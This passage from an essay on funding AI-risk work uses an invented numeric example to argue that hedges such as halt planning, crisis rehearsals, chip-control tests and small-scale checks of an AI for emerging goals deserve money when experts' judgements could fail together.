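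An invented example shows how much this can matter. A funder is 80% confident in a view of AI. If the view is right, the assumption has a 90% chance of holding, and doubling the hedge would add 0.2 points if the assumption failed. If the view is wrong, the assumption has a 40% chance of holding, and doubling the hedge would add four points if it failed. Overall, the assumption has an 80% chance of holding (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4), as in the table.

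The funder should ask how useful the hedge would be if the assumption turned out to be false, since discovering that would also cast doubt on the reasons for calling the hedge hopeless. The assumption has a 20% chance of being false, and 12 of those 20 percentage points come from the case in which the whole picture is wrong and the hedge works well. The hedge is therefore worth 0.08 × 0.2 + 0.12 × 4, or 0.50 points, about twice the 0.24 points from mainstream work. If the funder instead averaged the two estimates of the hedge's effect to get 0.96 points and multiplied by 20%, the hedge would seem to be worth only 0.19 points, because that calculation treats the two errors as independent.

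The same reasoning applies to governments. Someone who thinks governments will never restrain AI companies has reason to invest in technical work and to dismiss a halt as impossible. If a serious incident shifted political opinion, both judgements would be wrong at once, and the people who could have drafted a workable halt would have spent the previous years on other work.

This reply doesn't justify funding every neglected idea. Experts could be mistaken about any proposal they reject, and a funder cannot pay for all of them. When a hedge's estimated value is near zero, the estimate has more room to rise than to fall only if the hedge can do no harm. Biosecurity mostly meets that condition, but a badly managed deterrence policy could start the war it was meant to prevent.

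A funder who can't tell whether a hedge is hopeless can sometimes find out with a cheap trial. Researchers can build a small Scientist AI and look for signs of goals as it becomes more capable. A few companies and agencies can file response plans and rehearse a crisis before any government sets up a registry. An early halt is harder to try out, but engineers can test the chip controls and inspections it would require. Deterrence is the hardest to test, because a state learns whether its threat works only when a rival decides whether to believe it.
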